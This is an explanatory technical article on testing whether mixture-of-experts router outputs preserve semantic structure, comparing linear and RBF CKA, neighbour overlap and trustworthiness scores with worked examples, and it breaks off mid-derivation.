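# Testing whether a model's internal routing preserves semantic structure with CKA, nearest-neighbour consistency and trustworthiness

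## What does it mean for routing to preserve semantic structure?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given input. The design has become standard for large language models because it lets developers enlarge a model without proportionally increasing the computation needed for each piece of text. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), activates 16 of 896 experts, according to the announcement by Kimi (2026). A small component called the router chooses the experts separately for each token, which is a word or part of a word.

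*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) disputes a popular explanation of why such models work, which is that each expert specialises in one coherent domain, such as medicine or mathematics. If that explanation were right, texts with similar meanings should take similar routes. One way to check it is to identify what each expert does. Another is to test whether inputs with similar meanings have similar routing overall, without interpreting individual experts.

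Researchers can use three scores for the second kind of check. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares all the pairwise similarities in two descriptions of the same inputs. Nearest-neighbour consistency measures how many of each input's nearest neighbours stay the same between the two descriptions. Trustworthiness falls when routing places inputs with very different meanings close together. None of these scores is specific to routers, and all three need the routing as a table of numbers. We therefore start with where those numbers come from.

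### From hidden state to experts

At every layer, a language model represents each token by a hidden state h, a vector of d numbers. In a standard transformer block, the repeating unit of these models, an attention step mixes in information from other tokens before the MoE layer. The hidden state that the router receives therefore depends on context, so the same word can have different vectors in different sentences.

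The router itself is very simple. In the account that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give of current models, it is a matrix P with one row for each of the E experts, and it does a single multiplication:

g = Ph

The result g contains E router logits. Each logit is the inner product of the hidden state with one expert's row of P, so it is high when the hidden state points in the direction of that row.

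Next the layer turns the logits into positive weights. Many models use the softmax, which gives expert e the weight

s_e = exp(g_e) / (exp(g_1) + … + exp(g_E))

These weights sum to one over all the experts, and raising one expert's logit lowers everybody else's weight. Other models pass each logit separately through a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−g_e)), which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and normalise afterwards. The layer then keeps the m experts with the highest scores and drops the rest. If S is the set of selected experts and FFN_e is the sub-network of expert e, the output is

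y = Σ s_e · FFN_e(h), summed over the experts in S

Suppose a layer has four experts with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 for some token. The softmax weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With m = 2, only the first two experts run, and the layer adds 0.64 times the first expert's output to 0.24 times the second's. Some models rescale these two weights to sum to one, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27.

Kimi K3's router uses a load-balancing bias to select experts, which complicates measurement. *GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a router in which a linear map takes a hidden state of 7,168 numbers to 896 logits, and each logit goes through a sigmoid. The router then adds the bias, a separate constant for each expert, and selects the 16 experts with the highest sums. It computes the weights of those 16 from the sigmoid scores without the bias. Without load balancing, routers tend to send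 almost everything to a handful of experts and leave the others undertrained. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method. Because the bias is the same for every token, whatever the token means, the list of selected experts partly reflects load balancing. The bias doesn't directly affect the logits.

Networks can also route outside MoE layers. With Attention Residuals, a design found in Kimi K3 and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), layers take a learned mixture of earlier layers' outputs. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) reads the mixing weights directly from the model's computation.

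### Routing as a matrix

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as a matrix in which each row is the vector that a chosen layer produces for one of n inputs. Hidden states of size d give an n × d matrix. Router logits over E experts give an n × E matrix, so routing is also a representation under this definition. To be compared, two matrices must have rows for the same inputs in the same order, but they can have different numbers of columns. For Kimi K3, the hidden-state matrix would have 7,168 columns and the logit matrix 896.

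Instead of logits, a row can hold routing weights, marks for the selected experts or counts of how often a longer text used each expert, and the choice affects the scores. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts*, a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, studies models with several independent routers in each layer. It compares four routers that read different projections of the same hidden state. For each router, each of 50,000 tokens gets a row of routing weights, with zeros for the experts that did not run and the remaining entries rescaled to sum to one. The vectors going into the routers had an average linear CKA of 0.816 with one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The routing matrices reached only 0.365, so the routers arranged the same tokens quite differently even though their inputs were rather similar.

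The team also looked up which words lie close to a given word in each router's matrix. In one matrix, "congress", "council" and "committee" were close to "government"; in another, "law", "drug" and "policy" were. Both lists look sensible. The sample is small, but it shows that "semantic structure" is ambiguous, because a word has several defensible sets of neighbours and a router can fit one while missing another.

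We can compare two such matrices by measuring how close the rows for each pair of inputs are within each matrix, then checking whether the pairs that are close in one are also close in the other. We can't compare them column by column because the numbering of experts is arbitrary, and the twelfth expert has no counterpart in, say, a matrix of sentence embeddings (vectors that a separate model produces to represent the meaning of sentences).

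The idea comes from psychology. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Shepard and Chipman's 1970 work on second-order isomorphism, a correspondence that concerns "relations among relations", as *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* puts it. Neuroscientists later built a standard method on it. *Getting Aligned* gives the example of a monkey and a human who look at the same set of pictures. The two brains share no neurons, and researchers record from them with different instruments, but they can calculate the distances between each brain's responses to the pictures and compare the two resulting tables. Neuroimaging studies often simply correlate the tables, as *The topology of representational geometry* notes. A tutorial, *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, likens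 this to asking whether Madison, Wisconsin, has the same layout as São Paulo, a far larger city.

Routing preserves semantic structure to the extent that the relations between inputs in some standard of meaning, the semantic reference, reappear in the routing matrix. Preservation is a matter of degree, since routing can keep the broad divisions between topics and lose all finer distinctions. The definition is incomplete until someone specifies the reference.

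### Hidden states, embeddings and human labels

Studies of routing compare it with three different things, and it is easy to read a result about one as a result about another.

The most convenient comparison is with the model's own hidden states, which are already computed. Some agreement is guaranteed, because the difference between the logits of two inputs i and j is P(h_i − h_j), so inputs with nearly identical hidden states must also have nearly identical logits. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue from this that the similarity of hidden states explains the similarity of expert use, and they find the expected pattern in five trained models. This comparison tests whether the router preserves the geometry it receives, but that geometry sometimes has very little to do with meaning. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, the same researchers found that an exam question and a passage on the history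 of Wimbledon used nearly identical experts while the model was still reading the text. They attribute this to hidden states that converge across unrelated prompts, perhaps because late layers already prepare the start of the answer. A router in those layers can preserve the geometry of its hidden states perfectly and still not distinguish between topics. They conclude that nobody should expect distances between logits to match human standards unless developers train for it.

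An outside embedding is a better reference. Researchers pass the same texts through a separate encoder, a model trained to place texts of similar meaning near each other, and compare the routing with its output. Because the encoder does not use the router's hidden states, agreement with it is some evidence about meaning. Lasy and colleagues applied an encoder to descriptions of features rather than to the routed texts. They took the internal features that best predict the selection of an expert, had a language model describe each one, and embedded the descriptions with a small public encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The descriptions of features that lead to the same expert were mostly not similar in meaning.

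But an embedding is itself the output of a trained model, and different encoders give different neighbours. *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026), which studies a different kind of routing (assigning whole queries to one of several language models), reports how many of a query's 20 nearest neighbours come from the same source dataset as the query. On one collection of queries, EmbedLLM, the share was 44.75% with the encoder E5-base, 41.88% with ModernBERT-base and 49.46% with Qwen2.5-0.5B. On another, NineBy30k, ModernBERT-base scored higher than E5-base, at 64.73% against 58.33%. A router that matched one of these encoders exactly would therefore look imperfect when measured against the others. On a third collection, R2Bench, a representation built from regular expressions (plain text-matching patterns) reached 84.33%, slightly more than E5-base or ModernBERT-base. Wording and format can evidently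 be enough to group queries by dataset, without much grasp of what the queries mean.

That leaves labels and human judgements. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, used a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word, labelled for whether the word has the same sense in both. Since the word is the same, a difference in routing cannot come from its spelling. They counted how many selected experts the two occurrences had in common and found more overlap when the sense was the same, in all three models they tested. This is about as well controlled as a test of meaning can be, but it covers only word sense. Topic labels are broader but much coarser. Under the label "cooking", a bread recipe and a soup recipe count as just as similar as two bread recipes. *KG-Neighbor* (2026), a paper on drawing maps of embeddings, uses class labels for evaluation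 with the caveat that they "do not fully define semantic relatedness".

Direct human ratings of similarity avoid that bluntness, but they require people to judge a great many pairs. They are also hard to replace with a model, because a more capable encoder does not necessarily match human judgements more closely. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work in which object-recognition models that performed better often agreed less with human similarity judgements, and other work in which the representations of leading language models failed to match key aspects of human ones.

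Testing whether routing preserves meaning requires comparing it with an outside embedding, labels or human judgements. A high score against hidden states describes only the router, so papers that call routing "semantic" on that evidence alone have skipped the necessary comparison.

### Six sentences and two experts

In an invented example, sentences a, b and c are about baking, and d, e and f are about cycling. A single number represents the meaning of each sentence, so the semantic reference is a position on a line. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but one is enough to show what can go wrong. The layer has two experts, and the routing weights for each sentence sum to one.

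| Sentence | Topic | Semantic position | Weight on expert 1 | Weight on expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | baking | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| b | baking | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| c | baking | 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| d | cycling | 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| e | cycling | 11 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| f | cycling | 13 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The routing weights keep the two topics apart. The weight on expert 1 is at most 0.19 for baking sentences and at least 0.80 for cycling sentences, a gap of 0.61, while the weights within each topic differ by at most 0.09. The semantic positions are grouped similarly, with a gap of 7 between c and d and a spread of 3 within each topic. Plotting either column would show the same two clusters of sentences.

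Within the clumps, however, routing changes the order of the sentences. The baking sentences run a, b, c in meaning but a, c, b by their weight on expert 1. The distances are distorted more than the order suggests. Sentences a and b are the closest pair in meaning, 1 apart, but the most distant pair in routing, 0.09 apart. Sentences a and c are the most distant pair in meaning but differ by only 0.02 in routing. The cycling sentences show the same pattern, with d, e, f becoming d, f, e.

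If the layer sent each sentence only to its top expert, a record of the selected experts would show only the division between baking and cycling. The routing weights contain more detail, but in this case that detail is wrong. Whether such routing preserves semantic structure depends on whether one cares about the gap between the topics or about which sentences are nearest neighbours, and a score has to balance the two.

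## What does linear CKA measure?

Linear CKA depends almost entirely on the gap between the topics. It gives the six sentences about 0.93 out of 1, even though routing puts the sentences within each topic in the wrong order. This is because of how the score adds up similarities between pairs of inputs.

### From two matrices to one number

Let X be the n × d semantic reference matrix and Y the n × E routing matrix. Row i of each matrix describes the same input.

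The calculation starts by subtracting from every column its own mean, so that each row now records how an input differs from the average input. From here on, X and Y stand for the centred matrices. Multiplying each one by its own transpose gives two Gram matrices:

K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

The entry K_ij is the inner product of rows i and j of X. It is positive when the two inputs differ from the average in a similar direction and negative when they differ in opposite directions. Both Gram matrices are n × n, whatever the widths of X and Y, so CKA can compare them directly.

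The next step multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results:

⟨K, L⟩ = Σ K_ij · L_ij, summed over all pairs of inputs

The sum is large when the pairs with high inner products in one table also have high inner products in the other. Divided by (n − 1)², it is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. HSIC has an awkward property for our purpose: if every router logit becomes ten times larger, it becomes a hundred times larger. CKA removes this dependence on scale by dividing by the size of each table:

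CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

Here ‖K‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each treated as a list of n² numbers. It equals 1 when one table is a multiple of the other.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks, and they also give a second form that works with columns instead of pairs of inputs:

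CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of XᵀY is, up to a constant, the covariance between one column of X and one column of Y. The numerator therefore adds up the squared covariances between every coordinate of the reference and every expert, so the score is never negative. The two forms always give the same number, but they use matrices of different sizes. For 50,000 tokens, a Gram matrix has 2.5 billion entries, whereas XᵀY for Kimi K3's hidden states and logits has about 6.4 million.

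The column form also shows that a score of zero means no column of X covaries with any column of Y. The covariance could be exactly zero even if meaning determined the route, for example if a router sent both extremes of a semantic scale to one expert and the middle to another.

The score is much less useful without centring. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, the 2012 paper that defined the centred version, gives an example with two classes of points and a similarity function that separates them perfectly, apart from an added constant. If α is the share of points in one class, the older, uncentred alignment with the class labels is √(α² + (1 − α)²). That is only 0.71 when the classes are equally large, and it rises towards 1 as one class's share grows towards 100%. The centred alignment is 1 whatever the class sizes. Routing weights are particularly prone to this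 problem because they are never negative, so no two inputs can have a negative inner product until we subtract the means.

For centred data, linear CKA is identical to the RV coefficient, which statisticians have known since 1976 (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). Neuroscientists usually compare tables of correlations or cosines instead. CKA uses plain inner products, so inputs with long vectors count for more, and a few outliers can move the score considerably (*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024).

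### Why large directions dominate

Principal component analysis splits a centred matrix into uncorrelated patterns, each of which explains some share of the variance. Let u_i be the i-th pattern in X, written as a list of n scores with total length 1, and let λ_i be the variance that it explains. Let v_j and μ_j be the same for Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that

CKA = Σ λ_i · μ_j · (u_i · v_j)² / (√Σλ_i² · √Σμ_j²)

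where the sum in the numerator runs over every pairing of a pattern in X with a pattern in Y. The squared term is 1 if the two patterns are identical and 0 if they are uncorrelated. CKA multiplies it by both variances, so a match between two patterns contributes much only if both are large.

Linear CKA can stay close to 1 even when half of the variance in X is unrelated to Y. Suppose X and Y share one pattern that explains half of the variance in each. The other half consists of fifty patterns of 1% each, and those in X are uncorrelated with those in Y. CKA is then 0.5² / (0.5² + 50 × 0.01²), or about 0.98.

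*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows analytically that replacing a single component with noise of equal variance lowers CKA by approximately that component's squared variance divided by the sum of all the squared variances. If two components explain 90% and 10% of the variance, losing the smaller one lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.99. Normalised Bures similarity, a related measure, falls in proportion to the variance itself, so it would drop to 0.90.

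They also tested how much CKA can miss in practice. They adjusted random numbers until their CKA similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains was close to its maximum. In one of the recorded experiments, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots, and a simple classifier could tell from the recordings which one the task required. The classifier did worse on the artificial data, even when CKA was near 1. The team found no threshold for a "good" score that held across datasets, which is a reason for caution when 0.8 is described as high in a routing paper.

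This is why researchers describe linear CKA as a measure of coarse or global structure. When inputs fall into a few well-separated groups, many of them lie far from the average, so the division between groups usually produces large components, while distinctions within a group produce small ones. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) uses linear CKA to describe features such as clusters, and warns against treating it as a proxy for how well two models do the same task.

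An experiment with images illustrates the difference between coarse and fine structure. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) transformed the representations of CLIP ViT-L, a model trained on images and captions, to fit people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures. One transformation could rearrange everything, while another, called gLocal, had to preserve local structure. By linear CKA, the gLocal version was more similar to the freely rearranged version than to the original. But 76.3% of images kept their original nearest neighbour in the gLocal version, compared with 12.2% in the free version. When the researchers recalculated CKA with only the ten largest components, the results were similar to those with all of them. With only the other 758 components, the gLocal version was more similar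 to the original than to the free version.

When two representations agree on both coarse and fine structure, both contribute to a high CKA score. Kornblith and colleagues checked this in image classifiers by calculating CKA separately among the images of each class, where differences between classes can't contribute. The averages were similar to the overall score. But you can't tell from the overall score alone whether the fine structure agrees or only the classes match.

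Researchers disagree about whether large components deserve so much weight. Kornblith and colleagues defend the weighting because networks trained from different starting points develop similar large components, and because distances dominated by these components have been useful in other work. In the layer just before the output, two of their networks shared a subspace of about ten dimensions, which matches the number of classes they were trained to recognise. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) present contrary evidence in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*. They joined the first part of one image network to the last part of another with a single linear layer, then restricted how many dimensions could pass through it. They found that the size of a component did not correspond directly to how much useful information it carried. For routing, the largest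 component of the logits could therefore reflect something like text format, while distinctions in meaning are spread over many small components.

High variance can also lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two identical representations and adds strong, irrelevant noise to one across many dimensions. As the noise grows, CKA falls to at most the order of √(r/n), where r is the number of dimensions in the clean representation. For r = 10 and n = 1,000, that is about 0.1, although the noisy representation still contains everything in the clean one. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a router ignores meaning, because its logits may track meaning faithfully and also vary a great deal for other reasons.

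### Rotations, scaling and the numbering of experts

In the classification that Klabunde and colleagues use, CKA is invariant to orthogonal transformations of a matrix (rotations and reflections, including any reordering of the columns), to uniform scaling, and to adding the same vector to every row. Invariance to column order is essential for routing research because the numbering of experts is arbitrary.

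CKA's invariance to rotation can be a drawback for routing. Klabunde and colleagues note that it makes no sense to treat rotated representations as equivalent when the axes have fixed meanings, and in a routing matrix each axis corresponds to an expert. Suppose two tokens have logits (2, 1) and (2, −1), so both go to the first expert. Rotating the logits by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.7, 2.1) and (2.1, 0.7), and the tokens now go to different experts. The rotation preserves every distance between tokens, so CKA between the old and new logits is 1. A CKA of 1 between two sets of logits therefore doesn't guarantee that the same inputs share experts in both.

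CKA does change under most other linear transformations, such as stretching only one column. Kornblith and colleagues intended this. They disagreed with Raghu and colleagues, who had argued that a measure should ignore any invertible linear transformation because the next layer of a network could undo it.

Their first objection is that a measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives the same result for every full-rank matrix with at least as many columns as rows, because these transformations can turn any such matrix into any other. With Kimi K3's hidden states, this would happen for any sample of up to 7,168 tokens whose hidden states are linearly independent. Their second objection is that training is sensitive to scale. In the linear case, gradient descent (the standard training method) learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching some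 directions changes what a network learns.

CKA also suits routers better than canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for the combinations of columns in two matrices that correlate best. Each router logit is a linear combination of the hidden state's coordinates, so CCA would find a perfect match for every logit and give a perfect score even to a router with random weights. CKA would not, because it depends on which directions the router amplifies and which it shrinks.

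Linear CKA can be low even for representations that support the same function, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that for some such pairs it tends to zero. Unequally scaled, duplicated or redundant features can lower it. In a routing matrix, an expert whose logits have five times the standard deviation of the others' has 25 times their variance, and two experts with nearly identical logits count almost as one expert with double the variance.

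### The layer-matching test of 2019

Much of CKA's popularity comes from a simple test in the same paper by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, to sort the small pictures in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The networks had the same ten-layer design but different random starting weights. A good measure should score each layer of one network as most similar to the layer in the same position in another.

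Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time. Linear regression, which predicts one representation from the other, did so 45.4% of the time, and the mean correlation from CCA 1.4%. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time, since the test used nine layers and left out the output layer. HSIC, which is CKA without the final division, scored 22.2%, so normalising for scale accounts for a good part of CKA's success.

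An appendix to the paper reports the same test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, which makes it more relevant to routers. The results are less favourable to linear CKA. The test used representations from four points within each of twelve sublayers. Depending on the point, linear CKA matched between 73.6% and 95.6% of sublayers, while the mean CCA correlation, which had done badly on images, matched between 85.3% and 94.9%.

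Finding the right layer is a different task from detecting whether routing preserves meaning. Layers of one network can differ in their broad geometry, which linear CKA weighs most heavily, so a measure could find the right layer without responding much to finer distinctions between inputs.

### Making CKA more local

The K in CKA stands for kernel, a function that says how similar two rows are. Linear CKA uses the inner product. The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

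similarity of i and j = exp(−distance² / (2σ²))

This is 1 for identical rows and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so the score still doesn't depend on overall scale. The two middle columns of this table follow from the formula, and the last column gives their results on the ten image networks.

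| Bandwidth, as a fraction of the median distance | Similarity of a pair at the median distance | Similarity of a pair at a tenth of that distance | Layers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.000004 | 0.88 | 80.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 99.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 99.3% |

At a bandwidth of 0.2, the typical pair has almost no similarity, so only close pairs affect the comparison. At 0.8, distant pairs count as well, and the results in this test were the same as for linear CKA. The most local setting, 0.2, did worst, although that may only mean that broad structure is a better guide to a layer's position. On the transformers, 0.4 beat both other bandwidths at three of the four points, and 0.8 beat it at the remaining one.

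RBF CKA with a small bandwidth has problems too. As σ approaches zero, each input becomes similar only to itself, so both tables approach the same one, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and CKA approaches 1 for any two matrices without duplicate rows. (Raw linear CKA can also score unrelated matrices well above zero when there are few inputs and many columns.) Even with a small bandwidth, RBF CKA compares how close inputs are, which is stricter than comparing which inputs are closest. This difference affected the results when Gröger and colleagues compared vision models with language models. After correcting for chance, they found significant agreement on which inputs were neighbours, but RBF CKA with a small bandwidth showed no agreement.

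### The six sentences again

In the baking and cycling example, the weights on the two experts sum to one. After centring, the second column is therefore the first with its signs reversed, so the routing matrix has only one effective dimension, as does the semantic reference. The CKA formula then reduces to (u · v)², the squared correlation between semantic position and the weight on expert 1. The correlation is 0.965, so CKA is 0.93.

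The 0.93 comes mainly from the split between topics, which appears in both Gram matrices. In each matrix, every pair of sentences on the same topic has a positive entry and every pair on different topics has a negative one. Scrambling within topics changes only the sizes of the entries. In the semantic matrix, sentence a has an inner product of 33.8 with b and 21.1 with c. In the routing matrix, the order flips, with 0.23 for b and 0.28 for c, but this change is small compared with the gap between the positive and negative entries.

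Rearranging the routing weights shows how little the order within topics matters:

| Routing | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| Weights as given, with the order within topics scrambled | 0.93 |
| Same weights, with the order within topics corrected | 0.98 |
| Same weights, with the order within topics reversed | 0.89 |
| All of the weight on the top expert, so no detail within topics | 0.94 |
| Weights as given, but with those of c and d exchanged | 0.28 |

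Linear CKA is 0.09 higher when the order within both topics is completely right than when it is completely backwards. Exchanging the weights of one baking sentence and one cycling sentence lowers it by 0.65. A router that treated all sentences on a topic identically would score slightly higher than the router in the example, whose finer distinctions are wrong.

Without centring, the weights as given score 0.69 on the same data and the version with c and d exchanged scores 0.58, so a serious routing error would look minor.

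CKA with an RBF kernel detects some of the scrambling. For the original weights, it is 0.97 with a bandwidth of 0.8 times the median distance and 0.83 with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median. The narrower bandwidth reveals more of the scrambling, but few readers would guess from 0.83 how badly routing distorts the distances within topics.

Calculating linear CKA within each topic, as Kornblith and colleagues did for image classes, is far more revealing. It is 0.0005 among the three baking sentences and the same among the three cycling sentences. Three sentences are far too few for a real test, but the check takes little compute even with a few hundred per topic, and it would detect a router that only distinguishes baking from cycling.

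## What do neighbour consistency and trustworthiness add to CKA?

Calculating CKA within each topic showed how badly the example router scrambles its sentences, but it requires inputs that are already sorted into topics. Nearest-neighbour scores don't need this sorting, because they measure whether the inputs closest to each input in meaning are also close to it in routing. As long as there are enough baking sentences to fill a baking sentence's list of nearest neighbours, the gap between baking and cycling can't dominate the score.

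### Counting shared neighbours

Let A(i) be the k inputs closest to input i in the semantic reference, and B(i) the k inputs closest to it in the routing matrix, leaving out i itself in both cases. Neighbour overlap, the main form of nearest-neighbour consistency, is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k, summed over all inputs i

If k is 10 and four of a sentence's ten neighbours in meaning are also among its ten neighbours in routing, that sentence contributes 0.4. The score runs from 0 to 1. It depends only on which inputs are in each list, not on their order, so a neighbour that moves from first place to tenth still counts as shared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the distances have no effect either.

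Much of this score's current use comes from a debate about whether neural networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on one representation of the world. Huh and colleagues (2024) argued that they are in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even among models trained on the same kind of data. They then switched to neighbour overlap, arguing that CKA is too strict because it may not matter exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The same argument applies to routers. Whether a soup recipe is further from a tax form than from a football report has little to do with whether soup recipes share experts. The argument is reasonable, but it is less persuasive because they made it after seeing the weak result.

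### Similar names for different scores

Neighbour overlap has several names. Huh and colleagues call it the mutual k-nearest-neighbour metric. *Efficient visualization of chemical space* measures the same consistency with "average nearest neighbor preservation". Roy (2021), in *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction*, lists a separability index, defined as one minus the share of missing neighbours, which gives the same number. "Mutual" is especially confusing because it often describes two points that are on each other's nearest-neighbour lists within one space. Here it means that one input is on both of another input's lists, one from each space. Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, illustrate this with k = 1, where an image and its caption score 1 if the image's nearest image and the caption's nearest caption are also a pair.

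Different names for one quantity are a nuisance, but one name for several quantities can lead to wrong comparisons. Huh and colleagues give a formula that divides the number of shared neighbours by k, and then a summary table in the next appendix describes the score as "intersection over union". That is the Jaccard index, which divides by the number of inputs on either list:

Jaccard = |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / |A(i) ∪ B(i)|

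If two lists of ten neighbours share five inputs, the overlap is 0.5, but the Jaccard index is 0.33 because the union has 15 members. For a single input with overlap p, the Jaccard index is p / (2 − p), which is lower than p except at 0 and 1. This formula doesn't generally hold for averages over inputs. If half the inputs have identical lists and the other half share nothing, both scores average 0.5. If every input shares half its neighbours, the average overlap is still 0.5, but the average Jaccard index is 0.33. When a paper reports a "neighbour agreement" of 0.33 without a formula, readers can't tell which of the two scores it used.

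Label consistency differs more fundamentally because it uses only one list. It counts how many of an input's k nearest neighbours in routing share the input's label. The figures for queries from the same dataset in *Routing Without Embeddings* were of this type, although they described encoders. In the baking and cycling example, every sentence's nearest neighbour in routing is on the same topic, so label consistency at k = 1 is a perfect 1, even though all six neighbours are the wrong sentence.

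Label consistency can improve while neighbourhoods get worse. In *Comparison of visualization methods for an atlas of gene expression data sets*, Venna and Kaski projected 1,278 samples, each with measurements for 1,339 genes, onto two-dimensional maps. None of the maps preserved neighbourhoods particularly well. They also classified each sample by its five nearest neighbours to test whether groups such as cancer types stayed together. On the map with the most accurate neighbourhoods, average classification accuracy was higher than in the full data, and several cancer types had become more coherent. Discarding detail can bring the members of a group closer together, and a router could do this by ignoring everything about a text except its topic.

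CKNNA, or centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment, is a hybrid that Huh and colleagues derived from CKA. It multiplies the centred similarities of each pair in the two representations, as CKA does, but adds up only the pairs in which j is among i's k nearest neighbours in both:

Align(K, L) = Σ K_ij · L_ij, summed over pairs with j in both A(i) and B(i)

CKNNA = Align(K, L) / √(Align(K, K) · Align(L, L))

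The denominator pairs each representation with itself, so all k of its nearest neighbours count. When the k neighbours include every other input, the result is CKA without the diagonal of the Gram matrices. If every product in the first sum were 1, the sum would be n · k times the neighbour overlap. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) uses CKNNA for much of its main analysis.

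Because CKNNA still multiplies similarities, it can fall below 1 even when all the neighbour lists match. Like CKA, it also gives more weight to inputs far from the average, so two close neighbours near the centre of the data barely affect the score because their inner product is small. In the example, no sentence has a shared neighbour at k = 1, so CKNNA is 0, the same as the overlap.

### How trustworthiness grades the errors

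Neighbour overlap treats all errors alike. If routing replaces a bread recipe's closest neighbour with its second closest, the overlap falls by as much as if it had put a tax form there. Trustworthiness makes the penalty depend on how bad the replacement is. (The name has nothing to do with whether anyone should trust the model.)

Samuel Kaski, Jarkko Venna and their colleagues in Helsinki developed the trustworthiness score in the early 2000s to check maps of complicated data. Kaski, Nikkilä and colleagues (2003), in *Trustworthiness and metrics in visualizing similarity of gene expression*, applied it to about 1,400 yeast genes, each described by its activity in 179 mutants. No flat map can preserve all the similarities among such genes. Kaski and colleagues called a map trustworthy if genes that appear close together on it are also similar in the original data. For routing, the semantic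 reference replaces the original data, and the routing matrix replaces the map.

The Helsinki group use the k nearest neighbours rather than all points within a fixed radius because the density of data varies, so a fixed radius would capture very different numbers of points in different regions. They considered counting wrong neighbours, which amounts to measuring overlap, but decided this was too rough to distinguish between methods. Instead, they measure how far outside the true neighbourhood each wrong neighbour lies. They measure this distance in ranks, a choice they call arbitrary.

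The calculation goes through every input i. It finds the false neighbours, which are the inputs that belong to B(i) but not to A(i). Each false neighbour j has a rank r(i, j) in the semantic reference, where the closest input to i has rank 1 and the furthest has rank n − 1. Since j is outside the semantic neighbourhood, its rank is above k, and its penalty is r(i, j) − k. The score adds up all the penalties and divides by the largest total that could occur:

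trustworthiness = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] · Σ (r(i, j) − k)

Suppose there are 100 texts, k is 3, and the three texts closest to a bread recipe in routing have ranks 2, 5 and 40 in meaning. The text with rank 2 is a true neighbour, so it has no penalty. The other two have penalties of 5 − 3 = 2 and 40 − 3 = 37, for a total of 39. At worst, the three routing neighbours would be the texts furthest away in meaning, with ranks 99, 98 and 97 and penalties of 96, 95 and 94, for a total of 285. This recipe on its own would therefore score 1 − 39/285, or 0.86.

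The general worst case works the same way. If the k routing neighbours of an input are the k furthest inputs in the reference, their ranks run from n − 1 down to n − k. Subtracting k from each leaves penalties from n − k − 1 down to n − 2k, and the sum of these k numbers is

k(n − k) − (1 + 2 + … + k) = k(n − k) − k(k + 1)/2 = k(2n − 3k − 1)/2

Multiplying by n inputs gives nk(2n − 3k − 1)/2, the denominator in the formula.

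This derivation assumes that the k furthest inputs can all be outside the semantic neighbourhood, so k must be below half of n. Otherwise, the k nearest and k furthest inputs overlap, and the formula includes negative penalties that no error can produce. For the six sentences with k = 4, the formula's worst case would be −2 per sentence, and any routing error would push trustworthiness above 1.

*EpiVECS*, a 2023 paper on a tool for exploring epidemiological data, uses a different denominator, nk(n − k), which stays positive for every k below n. It is larger than the true worst case, so the scores are higher, though the difference is small when k is much smaller than n.

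Even with the original denominator, a score of 0 may be impossible. It would require every input to have as its routing neighbours the inputs farthest from it in meaning, and geometry can rule this out. In the example at k = 1, sentences a, b and c would all need f as their nearest neighbour in routing. But the routing weights in that layer lie on a line, where a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most two others, unless there are ties.

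Scores at the upper end need care too. Rearranging the formula gives the average penalty per routing neighbour:

average penalty = (1 − trustworthiness) · (2n − 3k − 1)/2

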